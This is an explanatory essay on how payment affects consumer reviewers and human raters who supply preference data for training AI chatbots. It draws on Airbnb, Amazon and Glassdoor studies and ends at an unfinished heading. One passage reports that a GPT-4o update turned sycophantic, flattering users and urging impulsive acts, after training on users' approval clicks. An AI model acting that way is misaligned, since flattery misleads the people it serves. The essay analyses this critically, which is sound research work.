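# What paid consumer reviews reveal about paying human raters for AI preference data

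## How paid reviews and paid preference labels work

Developers of AI chatbots pay people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. They call the records of these choices preference data, and use them to train new models and compare finished ones. Online sellers and shopping platforms also reward customers for reviews with discounts, coupons or refunds, and economists and marketing researchers have studied the effects of those rewards for years. Their research is useful evidence about how payment might affect raters, the people who compare or score a model's answers, partly because AI labs publish so little about their own practice. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models with human judgements, calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process.

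### From two answers to a trained model

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open question. But people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert considers this a core reason why comparisons work so well as training data.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe how they built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons at the chip maker NVIDIA. Each comparison starts with a prompt, which is a user's request together with any conversation that led up to it. Wang and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT. A company with its own chatbot can use its own users' prompts instead. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's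 models.

Two different models from a pool of 17 then each wrote an answer, and raters compared the pair. The raters worked through vendors, which are companies that recruit, pay and manage raters for AI developers. Scale AI supplied raters for general, scientific and programming questions, and Translated supplied them for questions in languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair independently, on a scale from −3 (answer A is much better) to +3 (answer B is much better) with no zero for a tie, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use another language model. The conversation before the answers averaged 2,638 characters and each answer averaged 1,695, so a rater had about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words, to read before choosing.

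Wang and colleagues combine the raters' scores for each pair of answers into a single label before training. Suppose that five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, where negative scores favor answer A. The researchers keep the three scores that agree most, here −2, −2 and −1, and average them to −1.67, which rounds to −2. The final label therefore favors A and does not reflect the two raters who preferred B. The researchers discard the comparison if even the three closest scores lie more than two points apart, or if any rater marks both answers as invalid. They keep pairs that average to zero in the published dataset but do not train on them.

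In the standard form that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, set out, the record now holds only the prompt, the two answers and the winner. The developer fits a reward model to thousands of such records. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, the reward $r$. To connect rewards with choices, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

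$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers answer A depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In the simplest case, a hundred raters judge one pair. If 73 of them choose A, the gap between the two rewards settles at about 1. If something about the raters' pay had raised the number choosing A to 80, the gap would grow to about 1.4, and nothing in the records would distinguish the seven extra votes from real preference.

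The raters' work is done once the reward model is ready. The chatbot writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers use a variant, direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. With either method, the raters' biases can pass into the finished model along with their judgement. Lambert lists a taste for long answers and for flattery among these biases.

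Developers also use raters to measure models, and the format can be the same as in training. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one or for a tie. Raters can also score one answer at a time, perhaps from 1 to 5 or against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), rubrics and pairwise preferences are the two dominant forms of feedback for training language models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

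Language models now do some of the rating. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, use OpenAI's GPT-4 as the rater. Wang and colleagues object that this limits the quality of the data to GPT-4's accuracy, which is 86.0% on a standard test for reward models. They also say that GPT-4 is biased towards its own answers and those of models that write like it, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 even though they had the strongest models. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data, and that the mix of human and AI feedback used to train the latest models is unknown outside the labs.

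### From a purchase to a published review

Sellers often pay for reviews, which researchers call incentivized reviews, when a product is new. A new kettle on a shopping site has no reviews, so shoppers hesitate to buy it and the site ranks it low, which keeps reviews from arriving. Sellers commonly respond by offering buyers a discount in return for a review, according to *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the empirical research. The Chinese marketplace Taobao has a programme of this kind designed for new products. A shopper buys the kettle, uses it for a week or two, leaves a star rating and a few lines of text, and collects the discount. The site adds the rating to the kettle's average and shows the result to the next shopper, who may or may not learn that the reviewer received a discount.

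Some sellers offer an unconditional reward, which goes to anyone who posts a review, whether or not it is favorable. Many platforms allow this because they do not regard such reviews as misleading. Other sellers offer a conditional reward, which goes only to reviewers who praise the product. In the crudest form, which Sterner describes, sellers used Facebook groups to recruit people to buy a product on Amazon, post a five-star review and take a full refund through another channel. Sellers do this because praise is profitable. Many studies in the survey find that more and better reviews lead to higher sales, a higher place in search results and buyers who are willing to pay more.

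### Three ways in which pay can alter ratings

Sterner models each review as the true quality of the thing reviewed plus an error. Errors that average zero cancel out as the number of reviews grows, provided reviewers don't copy one another. A shared bias remains, so the average of a thousand reviews can be as wrong as the average of ten. For anyone who pays for ratings, whether payment biases the errors therefore matters more than how large they are.

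Pay can change who answers. Selection bias is error that arises because the people who answer differ from those who don't, and it can occur without anyone changing their mind. If a hundred people bought the kettle, 30 might love it and give it five stars, 60 might find it adequate and give it three, and 10 might dislike it and give it one. Without a reward, half of those with strong feelings write a review, but only one in ten of the rest do, so the average is 3.8 stars. A reward that persuades all hundred to write removes this bias and lowers the average to 3.4, the true average of their opinions. With raters, selection bias can arise from who accepts the work at the wage offered. Liu and colleagues treat each label as a random draw from the preferences of a whole population, but a pool of raters who differ from that population will shift the result however honestly they work.

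Pay can also change what people say. Response bias is the error that occurs when people report something other than their considered judgement. Its best-known form in reviews is leniency, the tendency to give higher scores than the experience warrants. A shopper may feel obliged to return the favour of a discount, or may fear that the seller will withhold the money after a bad review. Raters have less reason to be grateful to a chatbot, but they have reason to give a vendor the sort of label it seems to want. Wang and colleagues found a pattern that might reflect this. Labels from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while labels from Translated's raters clustered around the middle of the scale. They suggest that the vendor may have trained its raters, openly or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the questions in other languages may have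 been easier and the answers to them closer in quality. Because each vendor handled different questions, the data can't show which explanation is right.

Finally, pay can change how much care people take. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison earns more per hour by reading less. Liu and colleagues expect that, without monitoring, raters will drift towards random labels to save effort, and they model a careless label as a coin flip. Coin flips pull every percentage towards 50 and so shrink the gaps between rewards, but they do not favour any kind of answer. Shortcuts do more harm because their errors all lean the same way. If hurried raters pick the longer or more confident answer, the chatbot learns to be long or confident. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, also warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. It is hard to say how common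 carelessness is. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but they also stress that two people can prefer different answers for good reasons, so some of the apparent noise may be honest disagreement.

These effects can work against one another, which probably explains why studies of paid reviews disagree. In the studies Sterner collects, discounts on eBay led to more positive reviews, even of poor products; paid reviews on Airbnb could be more negative; and rebates in a laboratory experiment brought in more reviews without making reviewers less honest. Sterner concludes that it is still unclear whether such programmes raise ratings, lower them or do neither. So if the average rating doesn't change after a reward is introduced, that is weak evidence that the reward had no effect.

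### Where reviewers and raters differ

In both paid reviews and paid preference labeling, someone pays for an opinion that cannot be checked against a correct answer. The person giving the opinion has to put in the effort of thinking, but the payer cannot see how much thought went into it. Someone else later relies on the combined opinions as if they were disinterested.

Reviewers, however, choose whether to write, and most of the selection in reviews happens at that point. Contracted raters are assigned items. They can skip work or leave a project, but they don't opt in to each item because they loved or hated it. They are selected earlier, at recruitment. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science questions and experience as a software engineer for code. Findings about which shoppers write reviews are therefore of little use for predicting which items a rater will label,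 but rather more useful for understanding who signs up.

Reviewers have also used the product, so someone reviewing a kettle knows whether the lid sticks. Raters often read an answer once, and the question usually came from a stranger, so they never find out whether the medical advice helped or the recipe worked. They can catch a false claim with a web search, but only if they stop to do one. This makes raters more prone to shortcuts than reviewers are, so the research on reviews may understate the danger. Having raters judge answers to their own questions would not obviously help. Lambert mentions that researchers have not settled whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

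Reviewers can usually read what earlier buyers wrote, and some adjust their star ratings to match. Wang and colleagues had their raters work independently, which removes that source of error, although raters who follow the same guidelines can still make the same mistakes. Shoppers can discount a review that looks paid for, and Sterner reports experimental evidence that more sceptical shoppers are less easily misled by fake reviews. A reward model, by contrast, is trained on every label the developer leaves in.

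The most important difference between paid reviews and paid preference labels is what the payer wants. A kettle seller gains from praise even if the kettle doesn't deserve it, but a lab training a model gains nothing from undeserved praise, because high marks for bad answers teach the model to produce more of them. Pay arrangements can reflect this difference. For an earlier NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Scale AI set raters' pay by project, required skills and local cost of living, among other factors, and its description of the scheme mentions no reward for favouring one answer over another.

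A lab that publishes evaluations is back in the seller's position. When a company announces how often raters preferred its new model to a rival's, the figure is partly an advertisement, and the company benefits from a higher figure whether or not it is accurate. The same raters, working for the same vendor and on the same screen, may have been producing training data the week before, when an error in the model's favour would have harmed the company.

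## Deciding who gives the ratings

A developer that wants preference data can collect free votes from its users, pay users to vote, or hire raters and assign them the work. Each arrangement misses some people, which can bias the ratings through selection. Experiments on paid reviews suggest that a reward can reduce this bias by bringing in people who otherwise wouldn't have left a review. They also suggest that substantial bias can remain, and that less biased ratings don't always help the people who rely on them.

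### Airbnb's coupon experiment

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment that Airbnb, a marketplace for short stays in other people's homes, ran between April 2014 and May 2016. The experiment covered listings that guests had booked but nobody had yet reviewed. Airbnb randomly assigned 326,515 of these listings to a control group and 328,080 to a treatment group. If a guest had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb emailed a reminder, which in the treatment group also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

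The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.17% to 37.01%, and the mean rating fell from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The fall looks small because the lower figure mixes guests who would have written anyway with guests who wrote because of the coupon. Fradkin and Holtz give enough detail to separate them. For every 100 guests, the coupon added 6.26 five-star reviews, 4.64 four-star, 1.44 three-star, 0.31 two-star and 0.20 one-star, or 12.85 in all. The mean of the added reviews is therefore

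$$\frac{6.26\times5+4.64\times4+1.44\times3+0.31\times2+0.20\times1}{12.85}\approx 4.28$$

That is 0.20 stars below the mean in the control group. Just under half of the added reviews gave five stars, more than a third gave four, and fewer than 2% gave one. So the guests who had been missing from the reviews mostly had a decent but unremarkable stay, and very few were angry.

This calculation assumes that the coupon did not change what the other guests wrote, and Fradkin and Holtz make much the same assumption in their estimates. If the coupon had raised those guests' ratings by just 0.05 stars, the added reviews would have had to average 4.18 to produce the same overall mean. The added reviewers may also have written kinder reviews than their real opinions warranted, which the experiment cannot detect. Guests have more reason to repay a reward with stars when the seller provides it, but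 this coupon came from Airbnb.

Even with the offer, 63% of guests left no review. In the coupon group, unreviewed trips were more expensive than reviewed ones and more likely to have led to a customer service complaint. The type of reward may partly explain this. Guests could use the coupon only within a year, on another Airbnb stay costing at least $75, so it was worth little to anyone whose stay had put them off Airbnb. This explanation is a guess, but rewards in kind generally appeal most to people who want more of the product.

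The added reviews did little for later guests or hosts. Fradkin and Holtz estimate that one added review brought a listing 9.1% more bookings over the next 120 days, about a third of a booking. But the bookings were shorter, and the researchers detected no change in total nights sold or revenue. Guests also did not end up in homes that suited them better. The complaint rate stayed the same, and people who later stayed at listings in the coupon group spent 0.08 fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, compared with an average of about 5.6. Some of the added five-star reviews may have gone to poor listings and misled the next guests.

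Most of these listings would have had a review soon anyway. About 45% already had more than one booking when the guest in the experiment checked out, and 72.8% of the control group eventually got a review, compared with 78.4% of the coupon group. The median first review came only six days sooner with the coupon. Airbnb also showed no average rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded it to the nearest half star, which obscured any difference that one review made. A revised version of the paper, *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022), reports that reviews also arrive quickly on a large home-improvement platform, where 89% of sellers with one review got a second, with a median gap of ten days.

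A developer who is thinking of paying for broader preference data should likewise ask whether the extra votes would change what the model learns. Suppose that 80% of volunteers prefer answer A to answer B, and that payment brings in 50% more voters, of whom 60% prefer A. The combined share is 73%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls from about 1.4 to about 1. The reward model still ranks A first. The change matters if A is, say, the friendlier answer and the chatbot has to trade friendliness against accuracy, because the size of the gap then affects how much accuracy it gives up. Airbnb's display hid small shifts by rounding ratings to the nearest half star, but reward scores aren't rounded this way, so similar shifts could survive in a trained model.

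### Voluntary, paid and compulsory reviews

Nobody knows what Airbnb guests who left no review thought of their stays. *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, by Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, dealt with the same problem by requiring some people to give a rating.

Marinescu and colleagues started with 188,623 reviews from Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, all posted in the United States between 2013 and 2016. Some reviewers had written unprompted. Others had looked at three items, such as salaries or other people's reviews, and had to contribute a review before they could see more. After adjusting for age, sex, education, length of service and employer size, the researchers found that unprompted reviewers were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one. The additional praise and criticism nearly cancelled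 out, so the averages differed by only 0.035 stars. Still, the rankings of some industries changed, with consulting above advertising and marketing in the prompted reviews but below it in the unprompted ones.

Glassdoor did not assign visitors to the two routes at random, and people browsing salaries may differ from people who come to leave a review. Someone in a hurry to see the next salary might also click a middling rating without much thought, which would produce fewer extreme ratings without making the ratings more accurate. Marinescu and colleagues accept that these data can't reveal the true distribution of opinion, so they also ran an experiment.

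They recruited 639 people through Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid each of them 20 cents for a five-minute survey. All had a main job elsewhere. Some participants, assigned at random, had to rate their main employer from one to five stars or lose the 20 cents, and nobody refused. With no further reward, these compulsory ratings averaged 4.02 stars, and the researchers treat them as the nearest thing to the truth. The other participants could decline and keep their 20 cents. When they had no further reward, two-thirds of them agreed to rate, and their ratings averaged about 3.45. (The text of the paper gives 2.30, apparently because it counts each refusal as zero stars.)

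Other participants got an extra 5 or 15 cents for the rating, or read an appeal to help others make good decisions about jobs. The third column of the table compares people who chose to rate with people who had to rate and got no extra reward. The last column covers only people who had to rate, so it measures how an offer changed what people said rather than who answered.

| Offer | Share who agreed to rate | Voluntary ratings compared with compulsory ones | Effect on compulsory ratings |
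|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | −0.57 stars | n/a |
| 5 cents | No clear increase | −0.29 | +0.02 |
| 15 cents | 83.9% | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Appeal to help others | 81.5% | +0.05 | −0.33 |

A 15-cent reward brought in more people and roughly halved the gap. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the reward reduced the bias because the remaining gap was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence with only about 50 people in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about 0.7 stars below the compulsory ratings to 0.1 above, so it includes the 0.57-star gap found without a reward. A 5-cent reward narrowed the gap just as much without clearly increasing the number of people who agreed. The researchers suggest that it changed which people agreed, but chance could explain the result equally well.

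The last column is more useful for judging whether money changes what people say. Neither cash reward noticeably shifted the compulsory ratings, although a study of this size could have missed an effect of a third of a star.

The appeal to help others cost nothing and left almost no gap, which makes it look like the best offer, but it also led people who were required to rate to give 0.33 fewer stars, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that people grow cautious when others may act on their advice. Among people who could decline, the appeal drew in more of those who thought well of their employers, which happened to offset the harsher ratings. A vendor that tells recruits their work will keep AI safe for millions of people may likewise be changing both who signs up and how severely they judge.

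The direction of the bias also varied. Volunteers were harsher than the full group on MTurk and more generous than the added reviewers on Airbnb, while on Glassdoor they were more extreme in both directions. A developer therefore can't correct volunteers' votes by assuming the bias always runs one way. Rewards also don't always change how ratings are distributed. Marinescu and colleagues cite earlier work on an American retailer whose ratings kept much the same distribution after it introduced loyalty points worth 50 cents a review.

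### Votes and clicks from volunteers

Much preference data comes from people who, like Airbnb guests who aren't offered a coupon for a review, are unpaid and choose whether to give a rating. People decide for themselves whether to visit Arena, the public comparison site, what to ask there and whether to vote. ChatGPT's users can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, or do neither.

OpenAI learned in April 2025 how badly such clicks can mislead. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

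OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much the clicks contributed to the problem.

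The evidence suggests that many of the users who didn't click may have liked the flattery too, so the problem was at least partly something other than selection bias toward users who enjoy flattery. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the results looked good overall. Its tests of this kind draw on clicks and side-by-side preferences, as well as usage patterns, which users generate without volunteering an opinion. If the silent users did like the flattery, paying everyone to click would have given OpenAI a more representative measure of the same misleading preference.

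The timing of the feedback probably contributed. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A ChatGPT user, like a rater, can approve of advice to confront a boss before anyone has tried it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, although none had explicitly reported sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Testers have an advantage in judging an answer that flatters a user who asks whether to quit a job, because it isn't flattering them. They know less about whether the advice fits the user, so there is a good case for collecting both kinds of judgement. But users' clicks are cheap and plentiful, and if a developer weights its data by volume, they will outweigh the more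 careful judgements.

OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would try a model early and comment on it. These volunteers could be good at finding faults, but their approval rate would be a poor estimate of other users' approval, because people keen to test unreleased chatbots are unlikely to be typical.

### Paying ordinary users for votes

At least one company paid the general public for preference votes on a large scale. Yupp opened in June 2025 with $33 million from investors. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) describes the scheme as it was at launch. Users typed a question, read answers from two or more models, picked the one they preferred and explained why. Yupp gave them credits for this feedback and promised more for better feedback. Users could spend the credits on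 further questions or exchange them for money.

The sums were small. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, a question cost 50 credits by default, which was 5 cents at 1,000 credits to the dollar. In Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, the reviewer usually received between 0 and 250 credits for a round of feedback, shown on a virtual scratch card. Users could withdraw up to $10 a day and $50 a month if they had a minimum balance, which was 6,000 credits according to Bankless and 5,000 according to Tom's Guide. Make Tech Easier later noted that they also had to be fairly active. The Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour but estimated the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour.

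Yupp's votes were meant for the same uses as contracted raters' work. In *Investing in Yupp*, a16z crypto, the company's lead investor, described the votes as preference data for evaluating models and for post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Tom's Guide reported that Yupp sold users' anonymised feedback to AI companies.

Airbnb's coupon and Yupp's credits worked on different groups. Airbnb wrote to people who had already stayed somewhere, so the coupon could only increase the share of a fixed group who answered. Yupp's credits also helped attract the group. A few dollars an hour, capped at $50 a month, will appeal to people who find that money useful and to heavy users of AI who want expensive models for free, but it is unlikely to attract many doctors or lawyers. Yupp could therefore have doubled its number of voters while making them less representative of the people who use chatbots.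 Paying anonymous strangers also makes it necessary to check their work.

The rewards could also influence what users asked. The Tom's Guide reviewer advised readers to ask about coding, image generation or logic puzzles, because difficult topics tended to earn more. If many users followed such advice, Yupp's data would have contained more puzzles than people normally ask a chatbot to solve, and a model's position on Yupp's leaderboard would have partly reflected its skill at puzzles.

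Yupp has since closed. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and several AI labs as paying customers, according to Infinity Compliance, but its founder, Pankaj Gupta, concluded that demand was too weak. He blamed the industry's move from standalone models to agents, which use tools and outside services to carry out tasks. Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* reported that existing users had until 15 April 2026 to download their data. The closure is evidence about the market for such votes, not their quality. Gupta's explanation is plausible because a user can compare two paragraphs in a minute but may need much longer to judge whether an agent did a job properly.

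### Contracted raters

A vendor that assigns items to its raters creates something close to the compulsory condition in the MTurk experiment. But the compulsory ratings in that experiment represented only the opinions of people willing to take a five-minute survey for 20 cents. A vendor's labels likewise represent only the people it recruited, however strictly it assigns items to them.

Before recruiting, a developer has to decide whose judgement it wants. For chemistry questions it wants people who know chemistry, not a representative sample of the public. For questions of tone or tact it probably wants people who resemble its users, and a pool made up mostly of graduates with free time during the day may not resemble them. Raising the wage for everyone may not reach a missing group. In the MTurk experiment, an extra 5 cents, a quarter of the base pay, brought in hardly anyone new. Recruiting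 the missing people directly seems more reliable.

Who gives the ratings also depends on who quits. The sociologist Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper investigation into the contracted raters who work on Google's AI products. Ten of them told the *Guardian* that they had become disillusioned. They said they worked in isolation under ever tighter deadlines and feared that the product was unsafe. Others were glad to have work in a weakening job market. Interviews with ten people who agreed to talk to a reporter can't show how common these complaints are. But if conscientious raters are the first to quit over tight deadlines, the average care in the pool will fall even if the remaining raters work as carefully as before. A developer who compares one model's scores from March with another's from September may then mistake a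 change of raters for a difference in quality.

Letting raters skip items can reintroduce the selection that assignment was supposed to remove. Suppose a vendor shows 100 raters two answers to a question about gun control. Twenty strongly prefer answer A and ten strongly prefer answer B. The other 70 have mild views, with 30 leaning towards A and 40 towards B, so the whole pool is split evenly. If everyone with strong views judges the pair but four in five of the rest skip it, the vendor collects 26 votes for A and 18 for B. A's 59% share is enough to produce a reward gap of about 0.37 where the true gap is zero.

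If raters can't skip items, a programmer who must judge an answer about drug interactions will guess or fall back on a shortcut. It is probably better to let raters skip but require a reason. The vendor can then send items skipped for lack of knowledge to a specialist, and watch for topics that raters avoid because they find them unpleasant or slow.

### What to record

A developer can do little about selection bias later if it keeps only the finished labels. For contracted work, the vendor should record how many people it invited, through which channels and at what wage. It should also record who declined, who failed the entry test, and who left and when. For each skipped item, it should log the rater and the reason. For votes and clicks, the developer needs to know how many users saw the answers and how many responded.

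The number of people who saw a pair can change the meaning of a result. If 100 people vote and 73 choose A, A looks like a clear winner. But if 1,000 people saw the pair, the share of the whole group who prefer A could be anything from 7.3% to 97.3%, and it would be 52.3% if the 900 who didn't vote were evenly split. Readers can use this number to see how much the conclusion depends on an assumption about the non-voters, though they can't use it to find out what the non-voters thought.

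Demographic records can't replace a log of skipped items, which can pick up differences between raters that the records miss. Developers often try to correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but this works only if the recorded traits explain why people answered. On Glassdoor they mostly didn't. Unprompted reviewers were 4.7 percentage points more likely than prompted ones to give five stars, and adjusting for age, sex, education, length of service and employer size reduced the difference only to 4.3 points. If raters who skip most political items also judge the remaining ones differently from raters who skip none, the labels on the skipped items are probably lopsided too, and the vendor still has time to ask the people who skipped them.

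## Deciding who pays the raters

Whoever pays the raters may care how the ratings turn out. When Airbnb, which has little stake in any one home, offered a coupon for reviews, average ratings fell slightly. Ratings have often risen when sellers rewarded reviewers themselves. But sellers also funded two of the schemes that did not raise ratings, so who provides the money seems to matter less than who picks the reviewers and who decides whether they get another reward.

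### Seller-paid reviews on Amazon

Until October 2016, Amazon let sellers give products away in return for reviews, provided the reviewers disclosed the gift. Park, Shin and Xie (2023), in *Disclosure in Incentivized Reviews*, studied 5,273 products that had received such reviews. In September 2016 they collected all 654,463 reviews of these products and found 241,831 paid reviews by searching the text for disclaimers. They compared these with 310,580 verified reviews, which Amazon marks as coming from people who bought the product on its site.

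The paid reviews averaged 4.73 stars and the verified ones 4.08. Fewer than 1% of paid reviews gave one star, compared with 11% of verified reviews. This gap could be innocent if sellers mostly gave away their best products, so Park and colleagues estimated an equation with product fixed effects:

$$\text{rating}_{ij}=\alpha\,\text{paid}_{ij}+\beta X_{ij}+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the product and $j$ the review, and "paid" equals 1 for a paid review and 0 for a verified one. The fixed effect $\gamma_i$ gives each product its own baseline, which accounts for anything about it that stays the same, such as how well it is made. $X$ contains the reviewer's rank on Amazon, how many reviews they had written, and when the review appeared. $\alpha$ then measures the gap between paid and verified reviews of the same product. If a good kettle gets 4.9 stars from paid reviewers and 4.5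 from verified ones, and a poor toaster gets 4.1 and 3.5, the estimate depends on the gaps of 0.4 and 0.6, so it isn't inflated if sellers gave away more kettles than toasters.

Park and colleagues estimate $\alpha$ at 0.48 stars, with a standard error of 0.009. To check whether people who accept free products are simply easier to please, they looked at 620 of Amazon's 1,000 top-ranked reviewers who had written both paid and unpaid reviews. These reviewers gave 0.17 stars more in their paid reviews than in their own unpaid ones.

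The 0.17-star estimate and the estimate of the full gap cover different people, so subtracting one from the other doesn't divide the gap into 0.17 stars of response bias and 0.31 stars of selection bias.

Top-ranked reviewers are a small and unusual group, and each of them rated different products when the products were free than when they paid for them. A reviewer might accept a free speaker because it looks good and buy a phone charger in a hurry.

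Verified reviews are also an imperfect benchmark. Sellers may have secretly paid for some of them, in which case the true inflation would be larger than 0.48 stars. But satisfied buyers may not bother to post a review, while someone who accepts a free kettle has promised one whether or not they like it, so selection could account for some of the gap.

Paid reviews inflated ratings more for lower-quality products. Park and colleagues studied 105 appliances and electronic devices that the testing organisation Consumer Reports had scored for quality. Their estimates imply that paid reviews added about 0.49 stars to a product at the bottom of its category and 0.12 to one at the top. This may be partly because good products have less room to rise on a five-star scale, but shoppers lose most when inflated ratings lead them to buy a bad product.

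### Why disclosure did not cure the bias

The US Federal Trade Commission recommends that paid reviewers disclose their reward. Disclosure could help by making reviewers more careful or by leading shoppers to give their reviews less weight. Every paid review in the Amazon data carried a disclaimer, but the ratings were still inflated. Park and colleagues suggest that disclosing a gift may relieve reviewers of guilt about a generous rating, or that reviewers may exaggerate because they expect readers to trust them less. They had no comparable set of undisclosed paid reviews, so disclosure may still have reduced the inflation.

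Park and colleagues studied shoppers using Amazon's ban on new seller-paid reviews, which began on 3 October 2016. Amazon deleted the old paid reviews gradually, and 35% were still on the site six months later, so the researchers could compare products that had lost some paid reviews with products that had lost none. They measured how each group's sales rank changed after the ban and took the difference between the two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as Christmas shopping.

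Sales rank worsened by 9.1% more for the products that lost paid reviews. The best seller is ranked number 1, so this does not mean that sales fell by 9.1%. The number of one-star verified reviews fell by 4.3%, or by about 3% after the researchers allowed for the change in sales rank. They infer that the paid reviews had persuaded some people to buy products that disappointed them.

Amazon did not choose at random which reviews to delete first, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban. As a check, Park and colleagues compared the same products on Amazon's American site and its British site, which did not adopt the ban until 22 November. Sales rank again worsened on the American site, and one-star reviews fell.

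A harder problem is that deleting reviews lowers both a product's review count and its average rating, and either could hurt sales. Sales fell more for products whose average rating dropped furthest, which suggests that the ratings mattered, but those products had probably also lost a larger share of their reviews.

Shoppers may have missed the disclaimers, failed to discount the ratings enough, or trusted reviewers more because of the disclosure. A disclaimer in the review text also doesn't change the average rating at the top of the page. Preference data has a similar weakness, since a typical preference record has no field for who paid the rater.

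### Amazon's own programme

Amazon still allowed free products through Vine, its own programme. Sellers supplied the products, but Amazon invited the reviewers, who chose one or two items a month from a list and remained anonymous to the sellers. According to an earlier manuscript on the programme, *Uncertainty-Reduction or Reciprocity?* (Pu, Kwark and colleagues, 2021), reviewers kept their place by posting feedback within 30 days, and their ratings did not affect their status.

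Park and colleagues compared Vine reviews with verified reviews of the same product for 432 appliances and electronic devices. Vine reviews were 0.035 stars lower (standard error 0.032), which was not a statistically significant difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 stars lower to 0.03 higher, so Vine reviews are unlikely to be inflated as much as the seller-paid reviews were. Vine reviewers also did not favour worse products.

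Park and colleagues think the difference comes from what each reviewer had to do to get more rewards. Active reviewers told them that sellers approached people whose earlier paid reviews had been positive and informative. The University of Florida's *Incentivized online reviews inflate product ratings, sales, even when disclosed* describes some of these reviewers as semi-professionals who wrote praise to protect their future earnings. Others consistently gave five stars but believed their opinions were honest. Sellers can inflate their ratings by repeatedly choosing such reviewers, without asking anyone to lie.

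The comparison can't show which feature of Vine made the difference, because Vine changed who picked the reviewers, whether sellers could identify them, and whether reviewers could lose future products for a harsh review. Amazon also invited experienced reviewers, who may be stricter than ordinary buyers. If they were, their strictness could hide a slight inflation in their ratings. The researchers adjusted for reviewers' rank and number of reviews, but those measure activity better than strictness.

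Free products from Vine also seem to have raised the ratings reviewers gave to products they bought for themselves. Pu, Kwark and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Reduction vs. Reciprocity*, matched reviewers who joined Vine with similar reviewers who hadn't, and found that those who joined began to rate their own purchases 0.093 stars higher. The data cover 2007 to 2009, before sellers began sending out free products on their own.

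The rise appeared only in categories where Vine offered samples, and it grew with the number of samples a reviewer had received in the same category. If gratitude to Amazon were the cause, the rise should have appeared across all kinds of product. Pu and colleagues conclude that reviewers learned from the samples what to look for, and so bought things they liked better. In a follow-up experiment, participants bought one of three flavours of cookie after receiving either nothing or one of four free samples. The results again supported the idea that samples helped people choose.

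This finding qualifies the Vine result but does not overturn it. The verified reviews used as the benchmark include Vine members' reviews of their own purchases, so higher ratings in those reviews could hide some inflation in the Vine ratings. But even if Vine members wrote a tenth of the verified reviews, the benchmark would rise by less than 0.01 stars. The finding is more useful for showing that a reward can change how people rate items they weren't rewarded for reviewing, so comparing paid and unpaid ratings may miss part of its effect.

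### Rebates on eBay and Taobao

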